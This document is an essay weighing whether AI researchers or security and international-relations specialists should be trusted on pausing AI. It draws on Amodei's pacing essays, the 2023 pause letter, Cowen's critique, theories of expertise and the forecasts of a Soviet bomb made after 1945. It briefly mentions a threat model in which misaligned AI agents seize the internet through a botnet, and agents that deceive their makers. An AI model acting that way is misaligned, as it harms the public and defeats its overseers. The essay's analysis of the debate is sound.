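# Whose judgement should count on pausing AI and on the AI arms race: AI researchers or specialists in international relations and security

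## What a decision to pause AI requires someone to judge

Pausing AI means halting the training of AI systems above some level of capability, for a set time or until certain conditions hold. People who build AI have called for a pause, or for something milder, several times since a 2023 open letter, and critics have answered that knowing how AI works does not qualify anyone to judge treaties, rivals and governments. The dispute intensified again in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for a slowdown.

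AI researchers and policy specialists both claim authority on whether to pause AI. AI researchers are people who trained and work in machine learning, including the staff of AI companies and technical safety researchers. Policy specialists are people who study or work in international relations, game theory, arms control, diplomacy and national security. The groups overlap because some machine-learning researchers have moved into think tanks and government institutes, and AI companies employ former officials. Amodei started out as a biologist, moved into AI in 2014 and now writes about export controls and coordination with China.

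Amodei wants pacing, which means deliberately slowing progress across all the leading developers without stopping training. He asks companies to take enough time to align their models (roughly, to make them pursue what their makers intend) and to let outside evaluators confirm the work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Someone can therefore favour pacing and oppose a pause, but has to judge the same things to reach either view.

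### Five judgements in one decision

One judgement is how large the danger is and how near. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Evidence for a claim like this comes from experiments on models and from incidents, so AI researchers hold most of it, but they disagree about what it shows. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and calls even the safety standard Anthropic aims at "woefully inadequate".

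Someone deciding on a pause must also judge what share of the danger it would remove. However large the danger, a pause would be useless if nobody knew what to do with the time. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He now believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

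Pausing AI would also delay its benefits. Amodei expects that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. If he is right, a year of delay would mean deaths that AI could have prevented. But AI researchers are not obviously the right people to judge this. They can estimate when a model will propose a good drug, but how fast that drug gets through trials, regulators and hospitals is a question for doctors and economists, who belong to neither group.

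Someone also has to judge verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others keep it. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders with the access of an employee, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. That could work inside an American company, but verification between governments is much harder, as he concedes. The problem is both technical and political. An engineer can say what traces a large training run leaves, while an arms-control negotiator has a better idea of which inspections a state will accept.

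Critics press AI researchers hardest on their judgement of how rivals would respond. An AI arms race is a competition in which states or companies speed up development because they fear that a rival will get ahead. It is a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from restraint but each gains by breaking it, and game theorists have built formal models of it. Amodei holds that a Chinese lead in AI would be gravely dangerous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the argument about a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last and how a small advantage in models turns into military domination, questions that experience of training models does little to answer.

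The last judgement is how to weigh the benefits of a pause against its harms. People who agreed on the danger, the harm from delay, how well a pause could be verified and how rivals would respond could still disagree about how many years of delayed cures are worth one percentage point less risk of catastrophe, and technical training doesn't settle that disagreement.

People rarely keep these judgements apart. In a single sentence of his November essay, Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it can be built safely. His years in AI laboratories are directly relevant to the claim about safety, rather less relevant to the claim about benefits, and hardly relevant to what authoritarian states would do.

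### A worked example with invented numbers

A small formula shows how the judgements fit together. Put everything in one unit, the probability of a catastrophe or of a loss that the decision-maker counts as equally bad. The value of a pause is then

V = q·r − (1 − q)·b − c

where q is the chance that rivals comply, r is the risk that the pause removes if they do, b is the risk that it adds if they don't (because a less careful rival takes the lead, say) and c is the cost of delay. The pause breaks even when V is zero, which happens at

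q = (b + c) / (r + b)

As an illustration with invented numbers, let r be 0.04, b 0.02 and c 0.01. The break-even chance of compliance is then 0.03 / 0.06, or 0.5, so the pause is worth having only if rivals are more likely than not to keep to it. If the danger is greater, and a pause with full compliance would remove 0.08 rather than 0.04, the break-even chance falls to 0.03 / 0.10, or 0.3.

So a reader who puts compliance at 0.4 has to know which figure for r is right, because the pause loses 0.006 if r is 0.04 and gains 0.010 if r is 0.08. Estimates of compliance can matter just as much. If r is 0.04, a policy specialist who puts compliance at 0.4 gets a loss of 0.006, while one who puts it at 0.6 gets a gain of 0.006. The result therefore depends on an AI researcher's estimate when r is in dispute, and on a policy specialist's when compliance is. If c is larger than r, the pause loses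 at any level of compliance.

AI researchers have the best evidence for r. Policy specialists know more about q, though it depends partly on verification and therefore on engineering. Estimating b requires both groups, because it depends on how a rival would use a lead and how dangerous its models would be. Neither group specialises in c. Estimating it requires knowledge of medicine and economics, and converting lost years into units of catastrophe requires a value judgement.

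The formula is crude. It treats compliance as all or nothing, when a rival could cheat a little and get caught after a month. It also treats q and r as independent, but they probably aren't, because a government that believes the danger is large has its own reason to comply. AI researchers who persuade both governments that r is high may also raise q.

### Which experts to believe

A legislator who needs these numbers usually can't work them out and has to choose between people who claim to know them. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/2-expert problem, in which two people who claim to be experts disagree and the novice has no opinions in the field that he trusts enough to decide between them. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might use.

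Novices can also judge experts by how they argue. A novice can rarely check an expert's premises, but he can notice when one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none. Goldman counts this as a modest sign of greater expertise, though he warns that a polished speaker can give the same impression without being more expert. The sign is harder to use in the pause debate because the two sides often answer different questions, one about the danger and the other about rivals, so their rebuttals don't address each other's arguments.

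Credentials and the appraisals of other experts help as well, within limits. A prize in computer science certifies skill in computer science.

Goldman's third kind of evidence is the number of experts who agree. He argues that another expert's agreement adds evidence only to the extent that it is independent of the views already heard. In an invented example, a researcher warns of grave danger 80% of the time when the danger is real and 40% of the time when it isn't. Her warning doubles the odds, so a reader who began at 50% should move to 67%. A second, equally reliable researcher who reached the same view independently should move him to 80%. If the second researcher is just as likely to echo the first when the first is wrong as when she is right, the reader should stay at 67%. This matters for open letters, whose signatories may have read the same few papers and worked in the same few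 laboratories. In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it needs an illegitimate assumption, but he agrees that relying on the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea.

Interests are easier for an outsider to see. Goldman cites a finding that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a similar worry about Amodei, whose company is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. The worry is fair, but the direction of any bias is unclear, because a slowdown might protect a leading company's position and might also reduce its revenue. Policy specialists also have interests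 if their employers sell to defence ministries.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. His example is the claim that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. Only an astronomer could assess that claim in 2000, but anyone in Santa Fe can check it on the day by looking up. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have some way of knowing that the rest of us lack, and we can establish this without learning any astronomy.

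Goldman assumes that the novice has already found his two experts. The sociologists Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, consider who should count as an expert when political decisions can't wait for scientists to reach consensus. They limit expertise to specialists, who may well include people with long practical experience and no degree. Scientists outside their own specialism have no more technical standing than any other citizen. On this view, a researcher who works on image recognition has no special standing on whether advanced agents will deceive their makers, while a retired inspector who spent years counting missiles may have a good deal of standing on verification.

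They also note that the scientists closest to a controversy, often a dozen or fewer, tend to be less certain than colleagues who know the dispute only from condensed reports. That is a reason to be cautious about confident statements from the AI field at large, whichever side they take.

Collins and Evans also separate technical input from political rights. Experts contribute to a decision because of what they know, and everyone with a stake in it contributes as a citizen. Under this division, weighing the results of a pause is a political matter, in which AI researchers and policy specialists have the same say as anyone else. Collins and Evans admit that their starting point, that specialists are the best judges of truth within a specialism, rests on a preference for a certain kind of society and not on a proof.

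Critics who say that AI researchers have wandered out of their field are accusing them of what philosophers call epistemic trespassing. Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, applies the term to people who are competent in one field and pass judgement in another where they lack the relevant evidence or the skill to interpret it. His standard example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace and then promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for disease. Ballantyne argues that trespassing is common because many questions are "hybridized", meaning that answering them requires evidence or skills from two or more fields. Whether to pause AI is a question of this kind.

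In his account, trespassers have three possible defences: that the other field holds nothing relevant, that their own evidence already settles the matter, or that their skills transfer. He thinks these defences rarely succeed. Against the third, he cites an experiment in which people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare with the same underlying structure. An AI researcher with a good record on model capabilities still needs a record on Chinese foreign policy to show that the skill carries over. Critics of the researchers don't always mention that a security scholar who dismisses the danger without knowing the technical evidence is trespassing just as much.

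Ballantyne allows that an expert can make a conditional claim without leaving her field, which suits the formula well. "If rivals comply, a pause removes four points of risk" is a claim about AI, and a researcher can make it without judging whether rivals will comply. For the full answer, he suggests that people should "never trespass alone" but test their views on colleagues from the other field, and he names nuclear arms control among the problems that call for this.

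Not everyone accepts the rule. The economics writer Noah Smith, in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. Ballantyne partly answers this by defining a field by its questions rather than by university departments, but somebody must still decide which questions a pause involves. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers have the needed skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. They add that a trespasser must also know when to defer and to whom.

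### How to score a forecast

Following Goldman's advice to check track records requires a way to score them, and people who study forecasting use two measures. The first, calibration, is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives each of ten events a 90% chance is well calibrated at that level if nine of them happen.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of a single forecast. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, a 90% forecast scores 0.9 squared, or 0.81, and a 60% forecast scores 0.36. If it does happen, they score 0.01 and 0.16. The bolder forecast therefore scores slightly better when it is right but much worse when it is wrong.

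Over many forecasts, overconfidence worsens this score. If events happen 60% of the time, a forecaster who always says 60% will average 0.24, and one who always says 90% will average 0.33. Someone who knew nothing and always said 50% would do better than the second forecaster, averaging 0.25.

Neither measure applies directly to the decision to pause. Suppose a specialist gives a 30% chance that China would keep to a pause if the two governments agreed to one next year. If they never agree to one, there will be no outcome to score the forecast against. Much of the argument over a pause consists of forecasts like this, so the usable records come from related questions whose answers are now known, such as how soon a rival would build its own nuclear bomb or when a machine would pass a given test.

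## The 2023 pause letter and the objection that the wrong experts signed it

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, the Future of Life Institute called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories didn't quickly agree to pause, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Other AI research could continue.

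The letter makes claims well outside machine learning. It warns that machines might flood the news with propaganda, take people's jobs, or outnumber and replace humanity. Each worry falls under a different kind of expertise. A labour economist, for example, knows more about lost jobs than someone who trains neural networks. The letter also lists new institutions for governments to build, including a regulator for AI, a system for tracking large pools of computing power, and rules on liability for harm.

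On 29 March, Kahn (2023) reported that the letter had more than 1,100 signatures. By 5 May the Future of Life Institute had counted 27,565, and the total later passed 31,000. That month the institute published a list of about 110 prominent signatories, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Only two people on the list have job titles clearly tied to arms control or diplomacy: Rachel Bronson, then president of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and Geoffrey Odlum, a retired American diplomat. A few others work on AI policy or on catastrophic risks in general. Critics who thought the letter had too few policy specialists therefore had a point, at least about the names the institute chose to display.

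AI specialists didn't agree about the letter either, so anyone who wanted to defer to them on a pause would have had to choose which ones. *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, by Zvi, collected reactions from the first days. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thought that containing AI was neither feasible nor useful and that the letter overlooked harms already happening. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked why the pause should last six months rather than six weeks or six years, and how anyone would know when it was safe to resume. *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, a letter to readers from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the proposal ill-advised.

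### Cowen's case against trusting AI researchers

The economist Tyler Cowen argued against deferring to AI researchers in *Second-guess AI 'experts'* (Cowen, 2023). He wrote it in May 2023, just after Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern neural networks, had left Google and begun warning about AI. Cowen thinks America botched its COVID tests, kept schools closed far too long, vaccinated too slowly and did needless economic damage, while public-health experts often had the dominant voice. Their training teaches them to put safety first, and he fears that the country will repeat the mistake by trusting AI researchers on AI.

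The comparison is only partly sound. Experts who consider only disease could be expected to close schools and damage the economy. But faulty tests and slow vaccination are failures to protect health, and it isn't clear that a better sense of economic costs would have prevented them.

Aschenbrenner's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* draws a different lesson from the same pandemic. He remembers two loud camps, one for endless lockdown and one for letting the virus spread, and credits a few well-placed people with the better plan of making vaccines as fast as possible and relying on masks and voluntary distancing in the meantime. For AI, he proposes an equivalent crash programme of alignment research, but he opposed the 2023 letter. The programme would badly need AI researchers, but that doesn't qualify them to decide on a pause.

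#### The missing cost-benefit analysis

Cowen also complains that he hears no systematic cost-benefit analysis from the people who are worried. He thinks a proper one would count the cancers AI might cure, the other disasters it might avert, from asteroids to climate change, and the risks to America of pausing. It would also draw on labour economics, because freeing up workers has been one of the main sources of material progress. Cowen lowers his opinion of Hinton's judgement because of a single remark about jobs, that AI removes drudge work and "might take away more than that".

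Cowen has good grounds for this point, because the letter doesn't estimate the losses from a delay, which are c in the formula for the value of a pause. But he offers no estimate either, and the benefits he lists would matter much more for a ten-year pause than for a six-month one.

Zvi had already argued, in response to Cowen's first reactions to the letter, that a six-month pause would have very little downside. Companies could keep collecting data, refining GPT-4 and building products on it. They would train the next model half a year later, with methods improved by almost half a year of progress. He doubted that a leading company would lose a meaningful lead. He also thought the pause would do little to reduce danger directly, because the next model was unlikely to threaten humanity.

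On this account, r, b and c were all close to zero in 2023, so the formula gives a pause almost no value in itself. Zvi still wanted one because he thought laboratories that had cooperated once would find it easier to cooperate again when the danger was larger. In effect, he expected an early pause to raise q, the chance of compliance, for a later one.

Aschenbrenner expected the reverse. According to Zvi, he worried that calling for a pause so early would be crying wolf and would interfere with later alarms. This matters because, if he was right, the letter lowered the chance of a pause when one might be needed. How companies and governments react to a precedent or a false alarm is a question about institutions, and knowing how to train a model doesn't help much in answering it.

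Zvi also took seriously the possibility of a hardware overhang. If developers stop training large models but keep accumulating chips, the first big training run after the pause could produce a sudden jump in ability, which might be more dangerous than steady progress. He thought six months was too short for this to matter but had no easy answer for longer pauses. Estimating the size of such a jump is a question for AI researchers, so specialists in other fields can't assess all the harms of a pause on their own.

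#### Rivalry with China

Cowen believes that people who fear AI play down competition between nations, but his column has little argument about China itself. He lists among his starting assumptions that national rivalries "will always be with us", and puts the need to outrace China in brackets after it. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because permanent rivals can still agree to limit particular weapons. Cowen is also an economist making claims about international security, so by Ballantyne's standard he may be trespassing as much as Hinton was when he talked about jobs.

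The 2023 pause letter called for every key actor to join but gave no reason to expect that Chinese developers would. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was a prominent signatory, but a professor's signature is weak evidence of what his government would accept.

Zvi argues on technical grounds that training is the best stage to limit, because training a large model is slow and expensive and takes a great deal of specialised equipment. He expects China and others would find it much easier to ignore an agreement about any other stage, such as what people build on top of a finished model. If he's right, verification is less hopeless than it looks, though China might still refuse to sign.

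#### Who the experts are

Cowen then asks who is an expert in the ways many different AI systems will interact, and in whether they will hold each other in check as human institutions do. His answer is roughly that nobody is. The analysis has hardly begun, and it would require political science and other social sciences as well as computer science.

Cowen then makes the much bolder claim that experts from other fields often turn out to be more correct than those in the relevant one. His example is Albert Einstein, who in Cowen's telling urged President Roosevelt to build nuclear weapons in 1939 and said in 1954 that the world would be better off without them. Cowen believes most Americans accept the trade-off. One example can't show that outside experts are often more correct, and a popular policy can still be a mistake. Cowen partly concedes this by calling all such judgements provisional.

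*Against Conflating Expertise*, an online forum post about AI, makes the same claim, also with too little evidence. It argues that a master mechanic of printing presses in Gutenberg's time would not have been the best person to predict what printing would do to society. When a reader asked for other inventions whose consequences outsiders had predicted better than the inventors, the author named the internet and nuclear weapons, and credited the Victorian novelist Wilkie Collins with the idea of mutually assured destruction. The mechanic illustrates the claim well, but one novelist picked out afterwards doesn't show that outsiders generally predict better. Testing that would require collecting forecasts from both insiders and outsiders and scoring them.

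Cowen concludes that views on AI depend mostly on priors, the beliefs people bring to a question before they look at the evidence. His own are that decentralised societies are fairly robust, that the world has survived technological upheavals before, and that intellectuals too easily talk themselves into expecting doom. His opponents see societies as fragile and expect more from regulation. He admits that the question of who the experts are on which priors are more realistic "isn't quite answerable".

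That admission seriously weakens his opening. If nobody is an expert on the main question, neither AI researchers nor economists have special authority on it, and the comparison with the pandemic no longer helps us decide whom to listen to instead. Cowen also attributes too much to priors. Engineers can measure how much equipment a training run needs, and economists can study how quickly new drugs reach patients. Judgements depend mostly on priors where evidence is thinnest, as when people predict what a rival government would do under an agreement that nobody has yet written.

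Zvi thinks it is a bad argument against the letter to say that the wrong people signed it. He took Cowen to be demanding that researchers assemble clergy and politicians before asking their own field to stop doing something. He compared this to venture capitalists assuming that people who are bad at marketing must be bad at everything. He thinks it matters whether the ideas are right, not who holds them. He added that the letter was not a political proposal, since at most four organisations could train a model beyond GPT-4 in the following six months and they could agree not to.

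He overlooks the sentence in which the institute asks governments to step in if the laboratories fail to agree. A voluntary pause among four companies may need only their consent, but a moratorium needs laws and probably treaties, so it is fair to notice the absence of people who know about them. His advice to judge the ideas also doesn't help people like Goldman's novice, who looks at a proposal's supporters because he can't judge the proposal himself.

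### Whether security specialists stayed silent

One of Cowen's arguments is about facts and can be checked. National security specialists deal with dangerous threats all the time, he writes, and he asks how many had resigned to become "AI Cassandras". He hadn't seen a flood of protests. Perhaps, he suggests, they are used to the idea that serious risks are always with us. He thought enough of the passage to reproduce it on his own blog, in Marginal Revolution's *Who are the real AI experts?*

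Silence is weak evidence, however, when few people would speak up in any case. Suppose that a specialist would protest publicly 10% of the time if the danger were real and 2% of the time if it weren't (both numbers are invented). A reader who thinks the danger is 50% likely to be real should lower that to about 48% on learning that one specialist has said nothing, but raise it to about 83% if the specialist protests. The silence of hundreds of specialists would be stronger evidence if each had looked into the matter separately. It is much weaker if they share a reason for silence, such as never having studied the technical evidence, and many of them probably hadn't studied it by the spring of 2023.

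Some specialists spoke up within weeks. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, from the end of May 2023, is a single sentence that calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, and so did several people who had spent their careers on weapons and security:

- Angela Kane, former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs
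- Andy Weber, former US Assistant Secretary of Defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes
- Christine Parthemore, who runs a centre on strategic weapons at the Council on Strategic Risks
- Allison Macfarlane, former chair of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission
- Mark Beall, former director of AI strategy and policy at the US Department of Defense

The president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Robert Trager signed too. Cowen was wrong if he meant that nobody in the security world was alarmed, but right if he meant that alarmed specialists had not come forward in large numbers, because these are a handful of names among several hundred. Several of them had also left government by then, so they gave up less by signing than officials would have by resigning, which is what he was asking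 about.

The extinction statement doesn't mention a pause, so someone can sign it and still think a pause would be useless. Amodei signed it and still rejects a pause in 2026. Aaronson also signed, two months after asking his sceptical questions about the six-month proposal. The security specialists who signed therefore endorsed the claim that the danger is large, which is the claim they are least qualified to judge. Their signatures don't show what they think about compliance and verification, the subjects they know most about.

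A signature can also overstate what the signatory believes. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, signed the statement and had second thoughts within days. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier (2023) still thought catastrophic risk from AI and robotics was worth worrying about, but he expected people to see any new security risks long before they arrived. He told himself to learn not to sign group statements.

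In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which went much further than its 2023 letter. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely. Futurism's *Steves Unite* lists among them Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Turning Point USA, a conservative campaign group, reports that former National Security Adviser Susan Rice also signed.

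Mullen's signature is harder to dismiss than those of 2023, because he had held the most senior post in the American armed forces and he endorsed an actual prohibition. We still can't infer from it what most security specialists think. Lists of signatories leave out everyone who read the text and declined to sign, so they can't show what share of a profession is worried. By that time the Future of Life Institute was also collecting signatures from the general public, and it has since counted more than 134,000, but that total doesn't measure expertise.

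The two conditions for lifting the ban divide authority between scientists, who would judge whether superintelligence is safe, and the public, who would decide whether to allow it. This is close to the division that Collins and Evans propose between technical input and political rights. The 2023 letter already contained part of the idea in its objection to letting "unelected tech leaders" make such decisions. But nobody in this scheme has the job of judging whether other countries would keep to the ban, which would be a job for policy specialists.

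### Mittelsteadt on deference to technologists

Cowen was writing about whom the public should believe, while Mittelsteadt (2023), in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, looked at whom the US government had appointed. Mittelsteadt, who quotes Cowen's column with approval, is a computer scientist himself and was then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at Cowen's university.

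He finds technologists nearly everywhere. A robotics expert had directed the National AI Initiative Office. He counts 22 members of the White House's National AI Advisory Committee who are technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives, and only four with other backgrounds. He describes every member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in the late 2010s, as a computer scientist, a Silicon Valley insider or a bureaucrat from a technical agency.

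The last of these descriptions is the most relevant to an arms race but the least reliable. Mittelsteadt doesn't name the commissioners, and his categories are loose. An official who spent decades on military strategy could count as a bureaucrat from a technical agency, but a critic who complains that policy specialists are missing should count that official as one. The sentence shows that the commission was short of members from outside technology and government, but not that it lacked people who understood security.

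Mittelsteadt's best evidence concerns a different body, a task force that Congress set up to study whether the government should provide researchers with shared computing power and data. Congress required its 12 members to be technical experts, but the question was largely economic, since the worry was that high costs kept everyone except the big technology companies out of AI research. The task force wrote a 104-page report that included detailed plans for running the service but, by his count, only two paragraphs on whether the problem existed. He cites market research suggesting that computing costs were usually not a serious barrier. One can dispute that research and still accept his main point, that engineers who are asked whether to build something may skip that question and plan how to build it.

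The example supports Cowen on costs and benefits more than on China. The experts Mittelsteadt finds missing are mostly economists, lawyers and people who know about health care, copyright or education. He mentions national-security experts only in passing, as guests at planned Senate forums. An advisory body reformed as he wants could judge the costs of a pause much better and still have little idea how Beijing would respond.

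He also conflates the influence of scientists with that of companies. Much of his evidence concerns Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whose proposal to license powerful models soon led to a bill in Pennsylvania. The Center for AI Safety listed AI scientists separately from other notable figures among its signatories, and it put Altman in the second group. Legislators who copy Altman's ideas may be deferring to a company more than to science, and the remedy for that is to examine his interests, as Goldman advises, rather than his degree.

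Mittelsteadt wants technologists to stay. He cites a survey in which 87% of government leaders thought their agencies had significant gaps in AI resources, and the failed launch of Healthcare.gov in 2013 as an example of what happens when officials lack technical skill. He wants Congress to stop requiring technical backgrounds for leadership posts and to train other officials in AI. He likes a State Department trial in which diplomats spend several years on one technology. An official with that experience would know something about both AI and foreign governments, and answering Ballantyne's hybrid questions requires both.

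### The economists' statement that Cowen signed

Three years after his column, Cowen himself signed an open statement about AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced it on 13 July 2026, with more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal and Anton Korinek organised the statement with Tom Cunningham of METR, which tests AI systems. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) names Cowen among the signatories and reports that the total was approaching 2,000 two days later.

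Global News' *‘We must act now’ on AI’s economic impacts, says economists* quotes most of the four-sentence statement. The statement says that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It says AI could both displace workers on a large scale and raise living standards. The last sentence, which appears in the MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026), urges economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics and build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI towards complementing people.

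None of the statement's four sentences mentions a pause, a slowdown, China or any agreement between states. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* notes that it names no specific policy measures either. So by signing it, Cowen did not endorse the cause he criticised in 2023. He wrote then that the best way to create safety was to build and to address problems along the way, and someone who still believes this could sign the statement without contradicting himself.

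Cowen has moved closer to Hinton on jobs, or at least has signed a statement closer to Hinton's view. In 2023 he treated Hinton's suggestion that AI might take more than drudge work as a reason to doubt Hinton's judgement. The 2026 statement, which he signed along with some of the world's leading economists, lists large-scale job displacement among the risks. Cowen might reply that displacement is not permanent unemployment and that he always accepted that transitions are costly. That is fair, but Hinton's brief remark in 2023 could be read the same way.

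The statement also has the mix of fields that Cowen had complained was missing. Economists organised most of it, and AI researchers and company executives signed alongside them. Bengio and Acemoglu signed both this statement and the 2023 letter. Commenting on the new statement, Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, asked for "collective, democratic choices" rather than leaving the outcome to market forces, so he was not claiming that his own field should make the decision.

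Getting the right experts to sign didn't make the letter more rigorous. John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, said on a podcast from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that he was a little embarrassed for the colleagues who had signed. He said the standard procedure for economists proposing a regulation is to document a market failure, show how the rule would fix it, and consider how the rule itself might go wrong. In his reading, the signatories had done none of this, and they were asking to steer AI while admitting that they didn't understand what it would do.

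Cochrane asked of economists roughly what Cowen had asked of AI researchers, and four sentences are too few to meet either demand. Cochrane also said that America can slow AI down at home but not in China and, like Cowen in 2023, presented this as common knowledge.

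## The atomic scientists and the forecasts of 1945 to 1949

Cowen's example of a scientist who misjudged nuclear weapons was Einstein, who didn't build them. The physicists who built the bomb, and the officials they worked for, give a better test of whom to trust on an arms race. Both groups forecast how soon the Soviet Union would have its own atomic bomb, and we can check those forecasts against its first test, on 29 August 1949.

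In the spring of 1945 the Interim Committee advised Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, on atomic policy. Its Scientific Panel consisted of the physicists Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory. On 16 June the panel wrote in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political, social and military problems of atomic power.

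That disclaimer comes at the end of a document full of political advice. Earlier in it, the panel urged the government to tell Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it, and found "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It also doubted that a technical demonstration would end the war, which is mostly a claim about Japan's leaders. Two months later, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) gave Stimson their opinions on the future of national security in *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee*.

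On 11 June, seven Chicago scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the bomb, had argued policy at much greater length. The physicist James Franck was their chairman. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) made almost the same disclaimer as the panel, that they did not "presume to speak authoritatively" on national and international policy. But they felt obliged to speak because they knew of a danger that most of mankind had never heard of. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb to other nations in a desert or on a barren island, and then to seek an agreement on controlling it.

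Much of their argument is conditional, and Ballantyne allows experts to make conditional claims outside their field. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan might destroy the trust needed for an agreement, if one was possible. If none was possible, revealing the bomb would start an arms race, so the United States should reveal it as late as it could and use the time to increase its lead. They also said that control needed "study by statesmen and international lawyers", and offered only preliminary suggestions.

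The scientists' claims about the Soviet Union were weaker, because nuclear physics gave them no insight into what Stalin wanted. They claimed that Russia too would shudder at the thought of losing Moscow and Leningrad, so only a lack of mutual trust, not a lack of desire, could prevent an agreement. The Interim Committee sided with its own panel on 21 June, according to OSTI, the US energy department's office for scientific information.

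### How long the Soviet Union would need

Hardly anyone close to the project thought the American monopoly would be permanent, but people disagreed about when it would end. Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum discussed with the President*, told Harry Truman in April that no other country could catch up for some years but that the lead would not last.

Franck and his colleagues expected other nations to need three or four years to catch up with the United States once it had revealed the bomb. Some people at the Interim Committee's meeting of 31 May gave the same figure. The committee included Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, and his deputy James Conant, a chemist. Bush had already worried in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (September 1944) that a British and American monopoly could drive Russia into a secret effort of its own.

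General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, gave much longer estimates and kept changing them. According to the historian Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, he estimated about ten years in September 1945, 5 to 20 in October, and 15 to 20 in November. He gave the November estimate to the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945), whose chairman, Brien McMahon, got him to agree that it was a guess. Groves added that the true figure might be 40 or 50 years.

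The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest date that was even remotely possible. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb about ten months before that earliest date.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast | Implied date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some at the Interim Committee's meeting | May 1945 | 3 or 4 years | 1948–49 |
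| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | 3 or 4 years after the bomb is revealed | 1948–49 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | perhaps 6 years | 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years if done in secrecy | 1960–65 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
| CIA | October 1946 | between 1950 and 1953 | 1950–53 |
| Compton | May 1948 | at least 4 years, possibly not before 1970 | 1952 or later |
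| Many specialists on Soviet politics | 1948 | 5 to 10 years | 1953–58 |
| CIA | July 1948 | most probably mid-1953 | 1953 |

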